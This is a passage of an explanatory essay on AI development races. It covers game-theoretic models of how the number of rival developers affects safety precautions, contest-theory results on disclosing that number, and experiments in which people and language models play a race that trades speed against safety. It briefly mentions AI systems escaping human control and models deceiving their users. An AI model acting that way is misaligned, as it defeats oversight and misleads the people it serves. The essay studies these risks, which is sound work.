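Teams also respond to each other, so adding teams can lower $p$ itself. This is one way to understand Bostrom's other worry, that large groups have trouble agreeing to hold back. In the earlier example with two developers, each tested fully only if it was more than 5/6 sure that its rival would. Suppose each team needs to be that sure that all the others will hold back, and thinks each of them is independently 95% likely to do so. A team with three rivals is then 86% sure and holds back, but with four rivals it is only 81% sure and goes ahead. If all the teams reason this way and know about the newcomer, the arrival of a fifth team ends everyone's restraint, even though the newcomer is no more reckless than the rest.

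Bostrom is talking about teams with nearly state-of-the-art capabilities, so a better value for $n$ is the effective number of rivals, meaning those close enough to the front to affect a developer's decisions, rather than the number of companies that say they are building advanced AI. Bostrom expects the effective number to be larger when developers publish their methods, because they would then differ mainly in computing power and data. If so, secrecy about methods keeps some of these companies too far behind to be effective rivals, and a developer that counts all of them will overestimate the danger.

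Bostrom doubts that having many AI systems with similar abilities would make us safer. Some people think that if one escaped human control, the others might be able to contain it, but he points out that nothing guarantees the others would stay under human control either. Systems built from the same code might all have the same flaw. Projects that use different methods are less likely to share a flaw, but each extra project could introduce a new one.

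### Safety work that rivals can use

Some safety work, such as testing a project's own model before release, protects only the project that does it. Other work, such as finding a better way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, can help every project once someone publishes it. Bostrom expects safety work to be relatively open even if other AI research is not. Each project then has a reason to leave that work to others.

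Suppose each unit of shared safety work is worth 1 point to every project, and a project loses $g^2/2$ points by doing $g$ units, so each further unit takes away more points than the last. A project that considers only its own benefit stops at one unit, because any further work would lose it more points than it gained. With $n$ projects, the total is $n$ units. If the projects agreed to do what was best for all of them, each would count the $n$ points that a unit brings to the group and would do $n$ units, for a total of $n^2$.

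Two projects therefore do 2 units of safety work when 4 would be best for them. Five projects do 5 when 25 would be best, and nine do 9 when 81 would be best. Adding projects increases the total amount of safety work but widens the gap between that total and what they would all prefer. The gap would be even larger if we counted the benefit to everyone else.

Total work rises in this example because each newcomer's first unit of work is easy. If every unit were equally hard, and each added less benefit than the one before, the total would stay the same because a newcomer's work would replace work that others would have done.

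The example also assumes that a project benefits from safety just as much when a rival wins. A project with the maximum enmity of 1 sees no benefit in making a rival's AI safe, so it values shared work only for its $1/n$ chance of winning. Each project then does $1/n$ units, and the total stays at 1 however many projects there are. With an enmity of 0.5, five projects do 3 units in total and nine do 5. Higher enmity therefore leads each project to do less shared work, and each added project raises the total by less.

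Secrecy about methods can also make safety work harder to share. Bostrom considers the possibility that an adequate way of controlling an AI system will depend on that system's details. If it does, a project that publishes its safety results can't tell whether they will help rivals whose designs it has never seen. It also can't count on rivals' results working for its own system, so it has less reason to wait for them. Each project may then do more safety work itself, but much of that work will protect only one system.

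### Customers, courts and reputation

Developers have reasons to be careful whatever their rivals do. Askell and colleagues describe several that operate in most industries. Customers who know how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, an accident damages a company's reputation, and courts and regulators can make the company pay for the harm. The people who run and work in technology companies also care about the harm they might do. Askell and colleagues think such incentives most plausibly explain why drug companies, which also want to reach the market quickly, don't usually race to the bottom on safety.

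A few rivals could strengthen the market incentive to develop AI responsibly. A customer who is worried about a monopolist's product can't switch to another supplier. Askell and colleagues suggest that a company able to keep all competitors out would have a weaker incentive of this kind, though it would still have some. With two or three suppliers, customers can leave a careless one, and a tenth supplier adds little to that threat.

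However, customers can punish carelessness only if they can recognise it. Askell and colleagues compare advanced AI to the software in an aircraft, whose safety passengers can't judge for themselves. AI companies may not be able to judge their own systems well either, because they don't fully understand how a neural network reaches its decisions. If buyers can compare speed and price but not safety, more competition for their business could easily make safety worse.

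Many of the people an AI system might harm are not its customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a faulty car brake, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. The law can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the company has, so it has little financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds that amount. Small companies reach this limit sooner, so liability is likely to restrain many small developers less than a few large ones. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, are also hard to blame on any single company, and would presumably be harder to blame on one if there were more developers.

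The effect of regulation depends less on the number of rivals. If every developer has to run a particular test, none gains an advantage by skipping it, whether there are two developers or twenty. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that such regulation might be hard to achieve, because regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology and AI companies could move to countries with looser rules.

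They also think that markets and courts may do little to encourage safety if AI progress comes in a sudden leap. A company could then gain an enormous advantage before its customers could react, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no working court to hear a lawsuit against it. A developer that expects to sell AI systems for decades has good reason to protect its reputation, but that reason weakens once it believes that the next system, its own or a rival's, will decide the race.

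## What changes when a hidden number of rivals is revealed?

In the models discussed so far, every competitor knows how many others there are. A real developer may know only the odds, such as an even chance that it has one serious rival or five. Economists have studied contests in which the organiser knows how many players have turned up and decides whether to disclose the number. Their best-known result is that disclosure changes what each player spends but leaves average spending the same.

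### Spending against an unknown number

The result goes back to Lim and Matros (2009), in *Contests with a stochastic number of players*. They take the Tullock contest and suppose that each potential player takes part with probability $q$, independently of the others. With a prize of $V$, a player that knows it has $k$ rivals spends $Vk/(k+1)^2$. A player that doesn't know $k$ spends

$$x = V \times E\!\left[\frac{k}{(k+1)^2}\right],$$

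where $E$ stands for the average over the possible numbers of rivals, weighted by how likely each one is. As Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, point out, this is the average of what the player would spend if it knew the number.

With a prize of 120, a player spends 30 if it knows it has one rival and 16.7 if it knows it has five. If the two cases are equally likely and it doesn't know which it is in, it spends 23.3. To see why, suppose every participant spends $x$. One more unit of spending then adds $30/x$ to a player's expected winnings if it has one rival, and $16.7/x$ if it has five. On average the unit adds $23.3/x$, and since it costs 1, the player stops at $x = 23.3$.

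If the organiser discloses the number, the player spends 30 half the time and 16.7 the other half, which again averages 23.3. Its expected profit is 16.7 under either policy. Disclosure therefore doesn't make the contest more or less attractive to enter. In Boosey and colleagues' model, where players first choose whether to take part, they are equally likely to enter with or without disclosure.

A developer faces only one of these cases, though, and learning which one can change its spending considerably. A developer that thinks four and eight rivals equally likely spends 15.5. If it learns that it has eight, it cuts its spending by 24%, to 11.9, and if it learns that it has four, it spends 24% more, or 19.2. Disclosure is neutral only because these changes cancel out on average.

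Hiding the number can also lead players to spend more than the prize is worth. If each player plans for either one or five rivals and five turn up, the six players together spend 140 to win a prize of 120. They would have spent 100 if they had known the number. Lim and Matros call this over-dissipation, and it can't happen in the same contest when players know the number.

A player's spending also depends on how likely its rivals are to take part. A player with five potential rivals spends 19.0 if each is 20% likely to take part, 23.8 if each is 40% likely and 16.7 if all are certain to. Lim and Matros show that with more than two potential players, individual spending always rises and then falls as participation becomes more likely, while expected total spending keeps rising.

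A developer that doesn't know how many rivals it has shouldn't plan as if it faced the average number. A player with exactly one rival spends 30, but one that is equally likely to have no rivals or two spends only 13.3, because its spending is wasted if it is alone. *Contests between groups of unknown size* (2019) similarly reports that groups whose sizes are uncertain invest less in total than groups known to be of the average size.

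### What a developer can infer from taking part

The investor enthusiasm that funds one AI company tends to fund others, so a company's own existence may be evidence about how many rivals it has.

Suppose there are six potential companies, and a coin toss decides whether two of them, picked at random, or all six take part. To an outsider, the two outcomes are equally likely. But a company that finds itself in the race should think six is three times as likely as two, because it had only a one-in-three chance of being picked for the smaller race. It would spend 30 if it knew two companies were racing and 16.7 if it knew there were six, so without knowing, it spends $0.25 \times 30 + 0.75 \times 16.7 = 20$.

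If the number of rivals stays hidden, total spending is 40 in a race of two and 120 in a race of six. If the organiser discloses it, the totals are 60 and 100. Both pairs average 80, so disclosure lowers spending in the crowded race and raises it in the uncrowded one without changing the average total. *Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions with Affiliated Values* (Chen, Serena and Wang, 2019) reaches the same conclusion for a contest that the highest bidder always wins, when one bidder's participation makes another's more likely.

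Whether a real company should adjust its odds like this depends on how it entered the race. A company that investors funded during a boom has some reason to suspect that they also funded rivals it hasn't heard of, but a company that would have been building advanced AI anyway learns nothing about the number of rivals from being in the race itself.

Neutrality also holds in some cases where contestants differ in ability. In *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), each contestant knows its own skill but not the others', and picks one of several contests to enter. Telling contestants how many others have picked the same contest doesn't change their choices on average. This is closer to the position of a developer that has tested its own models but can't test its rivals'.

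### When disclosure changes the average

Revealing the number of rivals can raise or lower total effort, depending on how the cost of effort grows. *On Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions with Stochastic Entry* (Chen, Jiang and Knyazev, 2017) studies contests in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder always wins. It finds that hiding the number of bidders raises total bids if each further unit of bidding costs more than the last, and that disclosing it raises them if each further unit costs less. *When to disclose the number of contestants* (Jiao, Ke and Liu, 2022) finds the same for total effort in a Tullock contest that players pay to enter.

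A developer in a hurry probably faces rising costs, since it has to pay more to hire people quickly or get chips ahead of others. Suppose an effort of $x$ costs $x^2/2$. With a prize of 120 and an even chance of one rival or five, a developer that knows the number of rivals makes an average effort of 4.78, while one that doesn't makes an effort of 4.83. The average cost is the same whether or not the number is revealed, but a steady effort gets more done for that cost than one that varies.

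That is a difference of only 1%, but it is much larger when a player might have no rivals. If a player is equally likely to have no rival or one, hiding the number raises average effort by 41%, because a player that knew it was alone would make no effort. The large AI companies know they aren't alone, so rising costs may matter little for them.

The rule that turns effort into a chance of winning matters as well. Jiao (2011), in *Essays on Contests Design with Stochastic Entry and Information Disclosure*, presents joint work with Qiang Fu and Jingfeng Lu that treats a contest as a raffle in which an effort of $x$ buys $f(x)$ tickets, where $f$ can take many forms. Define $H(x) = f(x)/f'(x)$, where $f'(x)$ is the number of tickets that a further unit of effort buys. A player that knows there are $n$ players in all chooses the effort at which

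$$H(x) = \frac{V(n-1)}{n^2}.$$

A player that doesn't know the number of rivals sets $H(x)$ equal to the average of the right-hand side over the possible numbers. If $H$ is a straight line, hiding the number gives the same average effort as disclosing it. Jiao shows that $H$ is a straight line only in Tullock contests, where $f(x)$ is a multiple of a power of $x$. Hiding the number produces more effort than disclosing it if $H$ curves upwards, and less if $H$ curves downwards.

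For instance, $H$ curves upwards if an effort of $x$ earns $\ln(1+x)$ tickets, so that each extra unit of effort earns fewer tickets than the last. With the same prize and an even chance of one rival or five, a player makes an effort of 9.09 if the number is hidden and an average of 9.03 if it is disclosed. With an even chance of no rival or one, hiding the number raises average effort by 17%. Here too, disclosure makes little difference to average effort as long as a player is sure to have at least one rival.

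An organiser could also announce a range, such as three to six players, which is often all that outsiders know about a new industry. Jiao finds that announcing a range doesn't change average effort in a Tullock contest, and that where disclosure does matter, an organiser gets the most effort by announcing either the exact number or nothing.

Total effort may be the wrong thing to measure in AI, because the project that finishes first matters more than the rest. In the example with six potential companies, total spending averages 80 under both policies. Each company in the race spends 20 if the number of companies is hidden, and either 30 or 16.7 if it is disclosed, depending on how many are racing. Since the two races are equally likely, disclosure raises the winner's average spending from 20 to 23.3.

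Revealing the number can also have the opposite effect. Chen (2020), in *Disclosure policies in research contests with stochastic entry*, finds that with more than two potential bidders, hiding the number raises the winning bid if each bidder is unlikely to take part. Disclosure raises it instead if bidders are likely to take part and likely to value the prize highly. *Population uncertainty and revealing contestants* (2021) reports a similar pattern for the winner's payment, which is higher with the number hidden when few bidders are expected and higher with disclosure when many are. One likely reason hiding the number helps when few take part is that a bidder who learns it is alone has no need to bid anything.

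Real developers also differ in how likely they are to take part and how much they want to win. Chen and colleagues' result on curved costs doesn't extend to bidders with different chances of taking part. Fu, Lu and Zhang (2016), in *Disclosure policy in Tullock contests with asymmetric stochastic entry*, work out exactly when hiding the number produces more effort from two unequal players. The answer depends on how the players' chances of taking part affect the balance between them, so neither hiding nor revealing the number always produces more effort.

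Players can also try to win by damaging their rivals' work. Stäbler (2024), in *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, adds sabotage to a Tullock contest and gives cyberattacks between companies as one example. In theory, revealing the number of players changes neither average effort nor average sabotage, but the players produce more in total when the number is hidden, because a player who doesn't know it is alone still works hard and has no rivals to sabotage it. The difference again requires some chance that a player has no rivals, and Stäbler predicts it when that chance is at least 1%.

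### Why silence can give the number away

In all these comparisons, the organiser picks a policy before learning the number and then sticks to it. Lim and Matros also consider an organiser who learns the number first and then chooses whether to reveal it, and they find that this organiser always does.

Suppose the organiser wants as much effort as possible and can stay silent about the number of players but can't lie. The players know that the organiser has counted them. A player thinks there are equally likely to be two, four or six players in all. With a prize of 120, it would spend 30 if it knew there were two, 22.5 if it knew there were four, and 16.7 if it knew there were six. If it learned nothing from the organiser's silence, it would spend the average, 23.1.

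An organiser with two players does better by revealing the number, since each player then spends 30. Players realise this, so they take silence to mean that there are four or six of them, and each spend 19.6. An organiser with four players then does better by revealing that number, since each would spend 22.5. Players can therefore infer from silence that there are six of them, so they learn the number whether or not the organiser announces it.

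Developers would interpret a government's silence about their number according to what it wanted. If it wanted them to spend less, it would announce their number if there were six or four, so they would take silence to mean that there were only two. If it wanted them to take more precautions, and they behaved as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, it would prefer to announce small numbers. Silence would then suggest many rivals, which in that model is a reason to take fewer precautions.

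People may not follow this reasoning all the way. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) note in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* that experiments have found many cases where people withhold information that the theory predicts they will reveal. One proposed explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead.

An organiser who benefits from secrecy therefore needs a way to commit to it. Jiao suggests having an independent body certify the rules or run the contest, or relying on reputation if the organiser holds contests repeatedly. Neither would be easy in AI, where nobody runs the race and each company decides whether to announce its existence. A large chip supplier may come closest to an organiser, because it sees many of the big orders and earns more when developers spend more. But developers would learn little from its silence unless they believed it had a reliable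 count and was free to publish it.

Developers also have to trust the number they are told. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (2025) studies sellers who bid under false names to make an auction look more competitive, and finds that concealing the number of bidders is important for deterring this. A supplier or investor that gained from a race might likewise exaggerate the number of serious rivals. The same paper notes that when buyers arrive one after another, disclosing how many have already entered can affect who enters next. Announcing that there are nine AI projects could therefore discourage a tenth, affecting the true number as well as what developers believe.

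### Safety when the number of teams is unknown

Armstrong and colleagues didn't extend their race model to an unknown number of teams, but doing so requires only one change to their reasoning. The results below follow from their assumptions and that change, but are not their findings.

In the version where no team knows any team's capability, the expected gain from a tiny cut in safety is $\varepsilon se/\mu$ for any number of teams, as long as there are at least two. The expected loss is $\varepsilon$ times the team's chance of winning, which is $1/n$ with $n$ teams, so a team that doesn't know $n$ uses the average of $1/n$. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

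$$s = \frac{\mu}{e} \times E\!\left[\frac{1}{n}\right],$$

up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose that enmity and $\mu$ are both 1, and that a race is equally likely to have two teams or ten. A team would win half the time in a race of two and a tenth of the time in a race of ten, so its overall chance of winning is 30%. If the number of teams is hidden, each team chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the number is disclosed, the risk is 50% with two teams and 90% with ten, which also averages 70%.

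With $\mu = 4$, the risk is zero if the number of teams is hidden and averages 30% if it is disclosed. The difference arises because safety is capped at 1, which means taking every precaution. For a known race of two, the formula gives a safety level of 2, so teams choose 1. For a known race of ten, it gives 0.4, which means a 60% risk. When the number is hidden, the formula gives 1.2, the average of 2 and 0.4, so teams take every precaution in both races. In effect, a team in a race of ten is careful because it might be in a race of two, which it would have a good chance of winning.

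Chen, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions with Bid Caps and Stochastic Entry*, find that a cap can matter in an ordinary contest too. When bids are capped, an organiser gets the most spending by hiding the number of bidders. A shortage of chips might limit AI developers in a similar way. Hiding the number of rivals could then encourage developers to spend more as well as take more precautions.

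The benefit for safety disappears, however, if teams treat their own participation as evidence. Suppose there are ten potential teams, and a coin toss decides whether two of them, picked at random, or all ten take part. A team that finds itself in the race should think ten is five times as likely as two, so its overall chance of winning is one in six instead of 30%. The average risks of disaster are then:

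| | $\mu=1$, hidden | $\mu=1$, disclosed | $\mu=4$, hidden | $\mu=4$, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams think two and ten equally likely | 70% | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Teams allow for their own participation | 83% | 70% | 33% | 30% |

In the second row, hiding the number makes the race more dangerous in both cases. Teams give extra weight to the possibility of a crowded race because more teams would be in it. In the Tullock contest this extra weight did no harm, since a crowded race also accounts for more of the total spending. But each race can cause only one disaster, however many teams are in it, so here the extra weight just makes teams too careless when there are only two.

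The first row fits teams that rely on a public estimate of the number and don't adjust it for their own participation. The second row fits teams that could easily not have been in the race. AI developers probably include some of each, so we can't tell from the model whether hiding the number would make them safer.

The formula also can't be used if a team might have no rival. Suppose $\mu = 0.25$ and $e = 1$, and each team thinks it equally likely to have no rival or one. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ helps a team only if it has a rival, so the expected gain is $2s\varepsilon$, half what it would be if the team were sure to have one. The team wins 75% of the time without the cut, so the expected loss is $0.75\varepsilon$. The gain and loss are equal at $s = 0.375$.

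But a team would not stay at 0.375. If all teams chose that level, each would expect a payoff of $0.75 \times 0.375$, or about 0.28. A team that took every precaution instead would lose to any rival but would be certain to succeed if it were alone, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.5. If every team took every precaution, though, each would gain by cutting its safety slightly in case it had a rival. There is therefore no single safety level that all teams would keep to.

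A team that knows it is alone has nothing to gain from cutting safety, so it takes every precaution and there is no risk of disaster. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $e = 1$, a team that knows it has one rival chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the risk is 75%. A second known rival raises the risk only to 83%. When $\mu$ is 2 or more, however, the first rival adds no risk, because two teams that know about each other both still take every precaution.

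## What do people and language models do in experiments when the number of rivals varies?

In one experiment with the Tullock contest, telling people how many rivals they had raised their average spending by more than half. It would have left the average unchanged if they had played as the theory assumes. Researchers have also run experiments in which players choose between speed and safety, but those don't test the effect of knowing the number of rivals.

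### Telling people how many rivals they have

Boosey and colleagues put 216 students at Florida State University into groups of six, which stayed together for 41 rounds. In each round a student got 120 points and chose whether to enter a raffle for a prize of 120 more. Entrants then chose how many of their points to spend on it. In half the groups, entrants learned before spending anything how many people had entered. In the other half they never found out, even after the round.

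Students who stayed out got a fixed payment, 6 points in some groups and 48 in others. In the Nash equilibrium, 77% of people enter when staying out pays 6 points, so an entrant almost always has a rival. When staying out pays 48 points, only 23% enter, and an entrant has a 27% chance of having no rival and winning for free.

These are the averages for rounds 26 to 40, by which time entry had settled down:

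| Payment for staying out | Number of entrants | Share who entered | Spending per entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | Equilibrium, either way | 77% | 19.9 |
| | Disclosed | 57% | 35.4 |
| | Hidden | 48% | 44.6 |
| 48 points | Equilibrium, either way | 23% | 20.5 |
| | Disclosed | 37% | 45.7 |
| | Hidden | 36% | 28.9 |

Entrants spent more than the equilibrium amount in all four cases, as is usual in laboratory contests. When staying out paid 48 points, entrants who knew how many had entered spent 58% more than those who didn't. They spent more even though disclosure lets a lone entrant save its money, and 34 of the 35 entrants who learned they were alone spent nothing. Higher spending by those who learned they had rivals more than offset these savings. When staying out paid 6 points, entrants who knew how many had entered spent less than those who didn't, but a gap of that size would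 arise by chance about 11% of the time.

Whether hiding the number of bidders raises more money than disclosing it depends on the auction's rules. Boosey and colleagues cite an experiment by Diego Aycinena and Lucas Rentschler in which hiding the number raised more in sealed-bid auctions but less in auctions where bidders watched the price rise.

The students who knew the number also show how people respond to having more rivals. Converting the overspending rates that Boosey and colleagues report into points gives roughly these averages:

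| Entrants | Equilibrium spending | Staying out paid 6 | Staying out paid 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 46 | 68 |
| 3 | 26.7 | 39 | 47 |
| 5 | 19.2 | 29 | 29 |

Students who knew they had more rivals spent less. The drop was clear when students received 48 points for staying out. When they received 6, average spending fell roughly in line with the equilibrium, but spending varied so much that a simple trend test couldn't rule out chance.

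Two people who have entered face the same contest whatever they gave up to be there. Yet students who had passed up 48 points spent about half as much again against a single rival as students who had passed up 6. Boosey and colleagues explain this by supposing that people enjoy winning for its own sake and that people who enter and lose regret not having taken the payment. If $m$ people enter, a player who spends $x$ and wins with probability $p$ tries to make this as large as possible:

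$$120(1+mW)\,p \;-\; x \;-\; r(1-p)(x+\omega).$$

Here $\omega$ is the payment for staying out, $W$ measures the joy of winning and $r$ measures regret. The joy of winning grows with $m$, so beating four people feels better than beating one. Someone who loses regrets both the points they spent and the payment they turned down.

With one rival, spending more does a lot to avoid that regret. With four rivals, a player who spends more will probably lose anyway and also regret the extra spending, so having given up a large payment has less effect on how much they spend. Boosey and colleagues estimated $W$ at 0.96 and $r$ at 4.9. They then tested the formula on another 54 students, with a payment of 16 points. It predicted the main features of their spending, but less accurately than it fitted the original data.

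### Why doubt about having a rival restrains people

When students didn't know how many rivals they faced, they held back, which Boosey and colleagues attribute to the chance of facing none. Regret alone can't explain this, since these students had given up the same 48 points as those who knew.

Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2017) had found similar results in an earlier experiment, *Contests with group size uncertainty*. They gave each member of a fixed pool the same probability of participating, and participants chose their spending without knowing how many others there were. The usual overspending disappeared when a participant had a real chance of being alone. Participants overspent substantially only when the pool was large and each member was likely to take part.

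Uncertainty about whether there is a rival also lowers the equilibrium amount, because money spent when there is no rival is wasted. But these experiments suggest that it also removes much of what people usually spend beyond that amount. The explanation in the 2017 paper assumes that people don't weigh probabilities at face value. They often treat a small chance as larger than it is, which would include a small chance of having no rival. The paper also assumes that people enjoy a win more when they beat more rivals, so they expect to enjoy winning less when they might have none.

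The chance of being alone doesn't have to be large for students to hold back. In the later experiment, 36% of students entered when staying out paid 48 points and the number of rivals was hidden. If they entered independently at that rate, an entrant would have been alone only about 11% of the time. Random errors don't explain the restraint well. Boosey and colleagues calculated that students who chose with random errors would spend about 51 points whether or not they knew the number of rivals, but students who didn't know it spent 28.9.

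The leading AI companies know they have rivals, so they are closer to the groups in which students earned 6 points for staying out. In those groups, hiding the number of rivals did not clearly restrain anyone. But a developer that doesn't know its rivals' methods might know of a dozen rivals and still suspect that only its own technical approach will work. It would then have some of the doubt that restrained students in other groups, and news that another project had found the same approach might make it spend much more. This is a large extrapolation from an experiment in which students earned about $20 each.

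Disclosing the number of rivals also affected who entered. When staying out earned 6 points, students who disliked risk were less likely to enter if the number was hidden, but not if it was disclosed. When staying out earned 48 points, they were less likely to enter if the number was disclosed, but not if it was hidden. Among those who entered, disliking risk made no difference to spending. If companies behave similarly, a disclosure policy could change how cautious the competing companies are, as well as how hard each one competes.

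### More competitors and less effort

The psychologist Stephen Garcia and the legal scholar Avishalom Tor described a related pattern in *The N-Effect* (2009). In one of their studies, people took an easy quiz and tried to finish among the fastest 20%. They finished sooner when they thought they were competing against 10 people rather than 100. The study varied only how many rivals people believed they had, so it is a rare direct test of whether that belief matters.

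Garcia and Tor think that people compare themselves with their rivals less when there are many of them, and so feel less competitive. They found that having more rivals reduced competitiveness strongly among people who tend to compare themselves with others, and weakly among people who don't. They also found lower average scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, in places where more people took it at each venue. This evidence is weaker, because those places may differ in other ways.

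A less psychological explanation for the quiz result is that rewarding the fastest 20% in both pools doesn't give each person the same chance in both. Someone who expects to be faster than 70% of people has about a 20% chance of finishing in the top 2 of 10, but only about a 1% chance of finishing in the top 20 of 100. Someone who expects to be faster than 90% has a 77% chance in the small pool and is almost certain to succeed in the large one. Both might reasonably try less hard in the large pool, the first because extra effort is unlikely to win the prize and the second because it is unlikely to be needed. Only people near the cutoff would have more reason to hurry in the large pool.

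The students in Boosey and colleagues' experiment also put in less effort when they knew they had more rivals. But List, van Soest and colleagues found that effort can rise with the number of contestants if very good luck is common. More importantly for AI, nobody in these experiments could get ahead by being careless.

### A race in which safety costs time

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced a race game that experiments have since built on. In each round of AI development, every team plays Safe or Unsafe. A Safe team moves forward one step and pays $c$ for its precautions, while an Unsafe team moves forward $s > 1$ steps and pays nothing. The teams share an income $b$ each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize $B$. Teams that finish together split the prize.

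An Unsafe team may suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of this is $p_r$ for a team that is always Unsafe, and proportionally lower for one that is Unsafe only some of the time. The original game also includes a chance that someone detects and punishes unsafe work, but the experiments leave this out.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, set out the payments for $N$ teams. If $k$ of them play Safe in a round, each team earns

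$$\text{Safe: } \frac{b}{k+s(N-k)}-c, \qquad \text{Unsafe: } \frac{sb}{k+s(N-k)}.$$

The experiments use $b=4$, $c=1$ and $s=1.5$. If every team plays Safe, each earns 1 point per round in a two-team race but loses 0.2 in a five-team race, because the same income is split among more teams while precautions take as many points from each team as before. The immediate gain from being the only team to switch to Unsafe hardly changes, at 1.4 points with two teams and 1.3 with five. If extra teams make this race more dangerous, the main reason must therefore be the final prize.

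In Han and colleagues' model, teams copy the strategies of more successful teams, with occasional mistakes and experiments. The model doesn't assume that teams reason about any of this. Han and colleagues ask which strategy tends to take over, and whether the teams would be better off with a different one.

When the prize is close and much larger than the income from each round, two teams are collectively better off playing Safe if $p_r$ is above $1-1/s$, but Safe play tends to spread only if $p_r$ is above $1-1/(3s)$. With $s=1.5$, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. In the range between them, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, everyone would gain from safety but copying leads them away from it.

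The second threshold can be extended to $N$ teams. Han and colleagues' test for which strategy spreads amounts to supposing that a team is equally likely to have any number of Unsafe rivals, from none to all of them. A Safe team then gets a share of the prize only if it has no Unsafe rivals. An Unsafe team splits the prize with the other Unsafe teams and earns it $s$ times as fast, but keeps it only with probability $1-p_r$. Safe play does better if

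$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{sN\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N\right)}.$$

With $s=1.5$, the upper threshold rises from 78% with two teams to 88% with three and 94% with five. The lower threshold stays at 33%, so the dilemma zone between them grows. Han and colleagues also report that the zone grows with more teams, because a larger group is more likely to contain an Unsafe team, which then wins.

They find a different dilemma when the finish is so far away that income from each round matters more than the prize. Copying then leads teams to take fewer risks than would be best for them, and adding teams makes this dilemma more common too. In both cases, the number of teams matters even though no team in the model counts its rivals. Adding teams can make the race less safe just because teams copy whatever has been successful.

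### How people played the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a two-player AI race online. Each player ran a company and could see its rival's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players didn't know when it would end. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, or each won 50 if they were tied.

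Only a winner, or two companies that tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, and a company that had been Unsafe half the time faced half the maximum. A company that lost to its rival therefore faced no penalty for having been Unsafe. A rival's setback also did a company no harm, whereas in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model all teams suffer if the winner's AI causes a disaster.

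Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. They had preregistered a prediction that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups played Unsafe almost equally often. People's willingness to take risks for money, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict who would choose Unsafe either.

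This is far from what the theory predicts. According to Pham and colleagues, Unsafe play in the theoretical version of the game, at its standard settings, falls from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han later added the 10% condition, where play differed significantly from play in the other two. Their paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference. According to one caption, people played Unsafe more at the higher risks, but the regression estimates suggest they played it less.

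The clearest pattern found after the registered tests failed was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Players whose first choice was Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next. This was barely statistically significant when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice (p = 0.048), and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction. Averaged over all these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps because earlier Unsafe choices had put them ahead. The experiment therefore gives better evidence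 that people match a careless rival than that falling behind makes them careless. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that even these patterns don't show that one round's choice caused the next.

Every player had exactly one rival, so we can only guess how adding a second or third would change players' choices. If people match any rival that cuts corners, a larger group should become careless more easily, because it is more likely to include someone who starts with an Unsafe choice. But a player with four rivals might ignore a single careless one, or follow the majority.

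### How language models played it

Pham and colleagues had language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play the same race with different numbers of players. In each race, the same model played every company. Each company chose before seeing the others' choices for that round, and ordinary software kept score.

More players should make a single Unsafe choice more tempting. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and everyone plays Safe throughout. Each player's share of the prize is 50 points with two players and 20 points with five. If one player instead chose Unsafe once and nobody else reacted, that player would win outright and, even at the highest risk setting, have only a 10% chance of losing the prize. The expected prize at that setting would be 90 points, a gain of 40 points with two players and 70 with five.

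Two of OpenAI's small models played races with three, four and five players. They chose Unsafe this often:

| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players increased. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often with four players than with three, then less often with five. GPT-5.4-nano barely changed. These averages come from 180 races, with only ten for each combination of model, group size and risk level, so the rise at four players may be due to chance. At the lowest risk level, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 17% and 21% of the time at every group size.

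In separate two-player races, GPT-5.4-nano had chosen Unsafe only 50% to 58% of the time. Pham and colleagues had no two-player races that matched the larger ones, so this lower rate doesn't establish that a second rival makes a large difference and further ones make none. Adding players also changed the payments and made the instructions longer, so even the differences between three, four and five players may have little to do with competition.

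The instructions had a far larger effect than the number of players. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's executive from the most cautious of six levels to the boldest, Unsafe play rose by 51 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and by 98 for GPT-5.4-nano. The description also changed how GPT-5-nano responded to its position. With no description, it chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. With the boldest descriptions, it chose Unsafe more often when it was leading than when it was last. However, a player that has often chosen Unsafe is also more likely to be in front, so this reversal may not mean that leading made the model bolder.

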